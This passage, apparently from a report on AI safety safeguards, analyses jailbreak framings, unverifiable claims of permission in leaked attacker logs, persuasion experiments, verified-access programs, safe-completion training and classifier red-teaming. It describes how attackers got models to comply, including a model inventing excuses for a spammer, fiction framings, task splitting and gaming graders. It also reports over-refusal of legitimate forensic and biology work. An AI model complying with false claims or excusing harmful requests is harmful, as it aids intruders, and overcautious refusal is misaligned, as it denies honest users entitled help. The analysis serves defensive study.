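Han and colleagues tested on requests that were not in the training data, but they used PAIR for both training and the fixed test, so that test gives little evidence about new kinds of framing. Their test with an adaptive attacker is better evidence because the attacker could find its own framings. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and new jailbreaks but gave one combined rate for each dataset.

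In the retokenisation experiments, protection extended to some new changes but not others. Replacing eight random characters in each harmful prompt raised the untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. The trained models stayed at or below 1%, although their training contained no misspellings. But output-level training made two of the three models more vulnerable to an attack that appends an optimised string, while matching activations at the last token made all three more resistant.

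More variants of the same requests did not make up for fewer requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, output-level training with the full set of prompts reduced attack success from 39.4% to 2.2% on held-out requests from the same collection, and from 32.4% to 16.1% on requests from a different collection. With an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many ways of splitting each one, attack success was 20.6% on the same collection and 39.9% on the different one. If framings behave similarly, training on a few harmful goals placed in thousands of stories would protect a model less well than training on many goals.

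The effect of training can even depend on where the added text appears. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. They then gave it biographical facts about notorious people, which can lead a model to adopt their views, and rated how acceptable its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

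## Claims about the user that text cannot verify

A model trained to ignore every framing would treat a user who has permission to test a company's network the same way it treats an intruder, but anyone can claim to have permission.

### Two senders, one message

Suppose a new building manager asks a chatbot how to reset the office alarm code, explaining that they have just started the job and their predecessor left no instructions. Someone planning a break-in could work out what a new manager would write and send the same message, word for word. A classifier that reads only the text must give both messages the same score. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because identical text produces identical activations. Refusing at random doesn't help either, because both senders then have the same chance of being refused.

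Let $d$ be the share of senders who are dishonest, $F$ the share of honest senders the system refuses, and $T$ the share of dishonest senders it refuses. Then

$$\frac{\text{honest people refused}}{\text{dishonest people stopped}}=\frac{1-d}{d}\times\frac{F}{T}$$

If 1 sender in 100 is dishonest, the first fraction is 99. When honest and dishonest senders write identical messages, $F$ equals $T$, so the system refuses 99 honest people for each dishonest one it stops, however strict it is. If the dishonest senders worded their messages carelessly enough that a filter could refuse 80% of them and only 10% of the honest ones, the ratio would fall to about 12.

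Whether 99 refusals are too many depends on how much harm they cause and prevent. If each refusal means an honest manager spends an hour on the phone to the alarm company, refusing everyone is worthwhile only if stopping one dishonest person prevents harm that outweighs those 99 hours. Refusing prevents almost no harm if the instructions are in a manual that anyone can download. When the request is for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, a developer might accept refusing far more honest users to stop one dishonest one.

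A claim can still be weak evidence of honesty if honest people make it more often than dishonest people do. Suppose 1 in 100 senders is dishonest, and 60% of the honest senders say that they manage the building, but only 20% of the dishonest ones think to say so. Among the people who make the claim, 1 in 298 is dishonest. If the claim makes the model more likely to help, dishonest senders will learn to make it. Once all of them do, about 1 in 60 people who make the claim is dishonest, which is more than the 1 in 100 among all senders, so the claim becomes a slight sign of dishonesty.

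### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

Real attackers rely on such claims. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and related files from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed the material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos reports that users commonly claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, and in many cases were not asked for proof. Describing the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, also often worked. The analysis reports no elaborate disguises.

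In one case, an operator wanted to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and that the subject lines implied they had. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the operator's site, the model withdrew its objection and volunteered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. Yong and Bach had found reasoning models inventing excuses for plainly harmful requests, and here the model added an excuse to the one the user had already supplied.

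Models did not always accept such claims. Some asked for a link to the bug-bounty program or a written agreement on what the user could test. A model refused to run one exploit without written authorisation, but in other sessions with the same operator, a short claim of ownership preceded active attacks.

Cisco Talos calls its collection of logs significant but gives no success rate and no total number of logs, users or requests. People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than other attackers. Nobody sent the same requests with and without the claims, so the logs can't show what the models would have done without them. The logs do show that a plain, false claim can be enough to get a model to comply, but not how often this happens.

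The investigators faced the alarm-code problem too. Even with whole sessions and recovered files, they could not always tell whether someone was testing systems for a client or using that story to get the model's help. One user's files listed the authorised targets of a real bug-bounty program and looked legitimate. Another user described the work as a professional test, and some evidence supported this, but the user also attacked a server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target.

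### Persuasion with matched controls

Measuring the effect of a social cue requires two prompts that differ in little else. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania project, tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. The prompts asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, each received every combination of prompt and substance 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

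| Principle | Cue | Compliance, control | Compliance, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected figure asks | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already met a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done a favor | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The asker shares a bond with the listener | 23% | 45% |
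| **All** | | **35.3%** | **51.3%** |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Without the commitment principle, the mean increase falls from 16 points to about 12. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one.

In the published examples for authority and unity, the cue changes who is asking within an imagined scene. This gives the model no information about the real user, so the increase can't be a sensible response to evidence. But these prompts don't test the more common case of a user claiming to have a job or a permission. A model might give such claims more weight than the experiment's cues, or it might have learned to distrust them.

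The size of the effect also depends on the choice of substances. The researchers picked ones that the models sometimes refused and sometimes discussed, so compliance could rise or fall. A request that a model nearly always refuses might show a much smaller change. The compliance rates include partial answers that left out key quantities or temperatures. A language model scored the responses, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people who, according to PsyPost's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, checked 70 conversations.

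An earlier version of the study, with 28,000 conversations, found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1% in GPT-4o mini. That model did not reason before answering, and one of the requests was only to insult the user, so the smaller rise in the later study can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The newer models sometimes identified flattery in their written reasoning.

### Adjusting to stated intent

A stated purpose, unlike flattery, is something a model should take into account. OpenSafeIntent, the benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues described earlier, measures whether models do so. GPT-5.4 wrote the harmless, ambiguous ("dual-use") and malicious versions of each task to match in topic, detail and complexity. The main measure is the share of tasks on which all three answers are safe:

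$$\text{Triplet Safety}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i^{\text{harmless}}\,S_i^{\text{dual-use}}\,S_i^{\text{malicious}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $S$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose a model answers 80% of each version safely. If its failures all fall on the same tasks, Triplet Safety is 80%. If they fall on different tasks, it is only 40%, although the average is the same. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across all three versions more often.

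Models adjusted poorly overall. The 20 models averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures helpfulness and gives unsafe answers zero. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56. Part of the shortfall is inevitable, since a model can offer little safe help with a malicious request, but the average for ambiguous requests was also only 0.48. Most of the loss came from unsafe answers rather than excess caution. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a request safely, its answer to the ambiguous one scored just 0.04 lower.

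Across five wordings of the same ambiguous request, models gave only safe answers 53% of the time, only unsafe answers 21%, and a mixture 25%. Graders judged 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests to be unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the risk in the ambiguous requests they answered unsafely by asking each model which kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not detected the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe detail when answering the same requests.

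Unsafe answers to ambiguous requests may be more common than reported. In a check of one Llama model's answers to 120 prompts, the automated grader rated answers to the ambiguous ones 0.71 points less harmful than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Even a perfect score would not solve the alarm-code problem, because the benchmark tests how models respond to the intent expressed in the text. A burglar who knows this will send the harmless version of the request. How much the burglar gains depends on whether that version asks for the same information. Choosing a secure alarm and disabling one require different information, but a burglar and an honest user who ask how to reset the code need the same answer.

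### Checks outside the conversation

The alarm company can phone the number it has on file for the building, which a text classifier can't do. Suppose this check lets through 90% of honest callers and 5% of dishonest ones. Out of 10,000 callers, of whom 100 are dishonest, the company turns away 990 honest people and stops 95 dishonest ones. That is about 10 honest people refused for each dishonest one stopped, compared with 99 if it refused everyone. The gain shrinks if some honest people avoid the check. If half of them never attempt it, 5,445 go without help, or about 57 for each dishonest person stopped.

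The check works because it uses a fact from outside the message. A contract or letter of permission pasted into the chat is only more text, unless the model or its developer can confirm it with whoever issued it. A link to a public bug-bounty program is somewhat better because it shows which systems outsiders may test and under what rules, but it doesn't show that the user will follow those rules.

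An account's history can also reveal that a claim was false, though sometimes too late. In one case that Cisco Talos describes, a user claimed to be testing defences on a home network, but later messages indicated that the user controlled nearly 2,000 televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already written the basic attack tool. A developer that monitors accounts could suspend such a user before the next request. It cannot do this for an account with no history, and it will sometimes suspend a real tester whose work looks the same.

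### What the large developers offer

The harm from refusing honest users is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same information. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 case in which intruders broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.

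OpenAI began piloting verified access in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had programs that give approved users fewer refusals or more capable security models. The table draws on the help page for Daybreak (the current version of OpenAI's program), Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

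| Program | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Defence, such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use, risk | Advanced security testing and research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; business details for organisations | Defence, including checking reported flaws |
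| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing work | Authorised attacks on systems |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Google Fairwind | Organisations | Background checks on the organisation | Defence and research |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose | Biomedical and public-health research |

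Approving a user has little effect if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the separate filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red access, completed 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all the refusals came from the model's training, so OpenAI had to train a different model for approved users.

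These programs mostly verify who the user is and largely trust the user's claim to have permission to test a particular system. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. A verified user can still lie about a target, but the developer knows the user's name and can withdraw access, which is a stronger deterrent than the threat of closing an anonymous account. Anthropic also bars requests with stated malicious intent at every tier, but this rule doesn't catch users who hide their intent.

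### Privacy and exclusion

Verification requires people to give up some privacy. Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It also keeps data from everyone in the program to monitor for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. Google DeepMind requires organisations to track their employees' access and use. A security tester's stored conversations may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, so a leak could help attackers.

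Independent workers get less access than companies. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, individuals can normally apply only for the lowest tier. OpenAI's Blue tier does not reduce refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher gets the same safeguards as the general public. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work, and a capable newcomer may meet none of these requirements.

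An organisation's location and customers can also matter. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning organisations down, including their legal environment and the risk that someone could force them to hand over access. It also describes taking more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These may be reasonable grounds for caution, but an honest hospital security team can do little about the country it works in.

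OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, and offers special access only to selected institutions. OpenAI's biology terms also require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover certain third-party claims if they break the rules. A university with a legal department can agree to these terms more easily than a small laboratory.

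Dishonest users can switch to another model when one refuses. Cisco Talos describes a user who met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. A refusal may still delay such a person or force them to use a weaker model, but counting every dishonest user who is refused as "stopped" overstates the harm prevented.

Most people who give a reason for a sensitive question have no verification program to apply to. Anthropic's program covers only cybersecurity and leaves its other safeguards in place. A novelist researching a poisoning, a parent worried about a child's messages and a new building manager have no credential that a chatbot's developer could reasonably check. The model should therefore decide what to tell them based on how much harm the answer could do if the stated reason were false.

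## Judging the answer instead of the request

A developer can train a model to limit the harm its answer could do, rather than to act on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI built a method around this idea. It scores the answer and aims for safe completions, which are answers that help as far as the safety policy allows.

### The same information, requested twice

The two prompts that o3 treated so differently were requests for the same figures. The first listed the quantities to calculate and gave no purpose, so it read like an engineering exercise. The second opened with a question about how to do something hazardous, then listed the same quantities. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a design problem and went on to solve it. It classed the second as help with a weapon, concluded that the policy required a refusal, and refused. Anyone who received that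 refusal could have got the figures by rewording the first sentence.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the neutrally worded prompt to GPT-5, which they had trained with the new method. GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed the user to published standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a calculation template without numbers. This closes the loophole, but it also denies the figures to honest engineers.

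### Rewarding safe help

Training starts with fine-tuning on example answers. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the written safety policy, then picks one of three response modes. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, which is a general answer without operational detail. If it can't safely help at all, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. A second model discards unsafe examples, and the developers fine-tune on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompt.

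Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r=h\times s$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious policy violation gets $s=0$, a fully compliant answer gets $s=1$, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing the task or by offering good alternatives. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
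|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Safe outline | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer gets a low reward however helpful it is. The safe outline also gets a higher reward than the bare refusal, so training encourages the model to find something useful to say. But with these numbers, a full answer, as in the last row, gets a higher reward than the safe outline whenever its safety score is above two-thirds. The reward therefore keeps the model within the policy only if the judge lowers the safety score enough for minor violations.

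OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior. The rules used to depend on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate is now acceptable, but targeted practical help is not.

### Results on ChatGPT prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. They compared a controlled pair of models, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, two models that also differ in architecture, data and general ability. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the answers. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe answers.

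| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small rise | Rise | Rise |
| Ambiguous | Rise | Small rise | Up 9 points | Rise |
| Malicious | About the same | Up more than 1.0 | Up 10 points | Large rise |

The rise on ambiguous prompts in the controlled pair is the best evidence for the method, because the two models are meant to differ only in safety training and intent is hardest to judge on these prompts. Much of GPT-5's 9-point gain may come from its being a stronger model.

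The scoring scale helps explain the large rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1, and a response that only educates the user about safety scores 2. A model can therefore gain a full point by explaining its refusals, without giving malicious users anything they asked for.

Unsafe answers also became less severe in both comparisons, with a smaller share falling into the moderate and high categories of harm. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one on these prompts and roughly half a point more helpful.

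People who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated grader. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for a matched model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

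All these prompts came from ordinary use. Some users no doubt disguised their aims, but none had a reason to search for weaknesses in this particular training, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work against determined attackers.

### Stopping an answer midway

A developer can also leave the judging to a separate classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. Its "constitution" lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but restrict the purification of dangerous chemicals. Language models write examples of each kind, and other programs paraphrase and translate them. Two classifiers learn from the resulting examples. One reads the request, and the other scores the answer after every token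 and cuts it off once the estimated chance of harm is too high.

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. Participants knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours, and none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to use.

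The most successful participants mostly exploited the automated grader. Some reworded a harmful question into a harmless-looking one, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain many of the items on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The reworded questions may also no longer pursue the original harmful goal.

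On a sample of the participants' prompts, a safety-trained model without classifiers gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction came from the request classifier, although the answer classifier might have caught many of the same attacks on its own.

An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It lowered the success rate of automated attacks, including types missing from its training data, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals rose more than average for harmless chemistry questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty against the first generation eventually turned up one universal jailbreak.

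### Reading the answer with its request

A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the request. If the prompt sets up a code or an extended metaphor, the answer may look like innocent prose. A classifier that sees only the request can miss an attack if the harmful part is scattered through a long text and only comes together in the model's reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found both weaknesses in Anthropic's first system. They also found that the disguises often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another, so an attacker who got through might receive a poor answer.

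Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They made up for this by having a lighter classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe on the guarded model's activations, which adds almost no compute because the model produces those activations anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system averages the scores from both stages.

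The table lists a weakness as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
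| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because the rates are based on only 13 weaknesses in the first system and one in the last. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last system would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average. If discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

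The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, a fall of 87%. But the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and compared with that, the fall is closer to a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

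### Classifiers in current use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its newest general-access model, on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. The line began in June with Fable 5. Anthropic described that model's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with wider coverage.

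Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that these classifiers respond to requests for restricted tasks as well as to harmful outputs. When one fires, a less capable model answers instead. At launch they blocked almost all biology, including questions that were almost certainly harmless. Reframing a request does little against such a filter, because it reacts to the subject whatever the stated purpose, but it also sends harmless questions from students and doctors to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

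Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It hopes that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will reach only this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. That is far higher than the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, though a session can contain many exchanges and the newer classifiers cover more subjects.

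Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity classifier. A retrained version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do.

Testing has since become more automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a system that searches for jailbreaks of its biological-weapons classifiers. The company compared this system with bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests. It found weaknesses within 48 hours. This helps Anthropic repair its classifiers, but a well-equipped attacker might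 find the same weaknesses just as fast.

Classifiers can make up for a lapse in the model's own training. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), written by outside testers, describes an early variant of OpenAI's model that ran without its separate biology classifiers and rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused them from the start.

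The classifiers offer no protection when they are switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that they were off for 11 months in exchanges with Anthropic's contractors.

### When the user states a harmful aim

Intent still matters when the answer is judged instead of the request. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse a user who openly says they want to hurt people, even if the information they ask for is general enough to give anyone else. Yuan and colleagues keep this rule alongside the new reward.

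As with refusal training, users can evade this approach by not stating their aim, but they gain much less. When o3, which was trained to refuse, misjudged the intent behind a request, the user got the full technical answer. If the limit on detail holds for everyone, a user who hides the aim gets only the general information that the policy considers safe to share.

That depends on general answers actually being safe, and Uppaal and colleagues found that they often aren't.

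### Harm spread over several answers

Suppose a company lets its chatbot discuss cooking but not reveal the recipe for its famous sauce. A competitor asks what makes a sauce glossy in one conversation, which spices suit tomatoes in another, and so on, hinting at the famous sauce each time. Every answer could pass a check on its own, even though together they reveal the recipe. Each answer would then have $s=1$, and the reward has no term that scores the answers together.

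Participants in the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype tried splitting harmful tasks into parts that looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues argue that long processes are still hard to complete this way, because an attacker needs good answers at every step. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer per step, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

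They present the calculation as an illustration, and it is least reliable for tasks that split into mostly harmless-looking steps. If seven of the ten steps look harmless enough to pass every time, only the other three might be blocked, and the attacker gets all ten with a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22%. Further attempts would raise this probability, as would outside sources such as textbooks, which can supply the harmless steps.

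An exchange classifier can connect parts that appear in the same conversation, but even there, a few messages may be enough for an attacker. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns. To connect parts from separate conversations, a developer has to store the conversations and look for patterns later. Anthropic does some of this retrospective analysis. It reduces privacy, and it can't connect the parts when an attacker puts half the questions to another company's model.

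### Stories that mislead the judge

An answer written as fiction may hide a working procedure in dialogue and description. The judge must decide whether the details would work outside the story. Judges can disagree widely about such answers, as they did over the science-fiction attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Those judges could compare the answer with the original harmful goal, but a classifier on a public chatbot has only the reframed request. It has to infer what the user might want from the same text that misled the model.

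This also matters for training, because both parts of OpenAI's reward depend on the prompt as well as the answer. Suppose a full, unsafe answer would get $s=0$ after a plain request, but the judge would give it 0.7 when the request is framed as fiction. With $h=0.9$, the fictional framing raises the answer's reward from 0 to 0.63, just above the 0.6 for a safe outline. Training would then pass the judge's error on to the model, which would learn to give the full answer whenever the request comes as a story.

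Hiding the prompt from the judge would remove this influence but bring back the problem of coded answers. A developer could run one judge with the prompt and one without, then use the lower safety score, but this would cause more false alarms. The answer's wording can also mislead a judge, as with the guard models that sometimes accepted harmful text because it opened with a refusal.

Developers could measure the problem by pairing one fixed answer with several framings of the same request and checking whether the safety score changes. Yuan and colleagues report no such test. When Sharma and colleagues graded attacks, they had a language model turn any disguised text into plain English before scoring the answer. Developers could use a similar step to reduce a story to the practical instructions it contains and pass only those to the judge. This would add delay and cost, and if the model overlooked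 the instructions, the judge would not see them.
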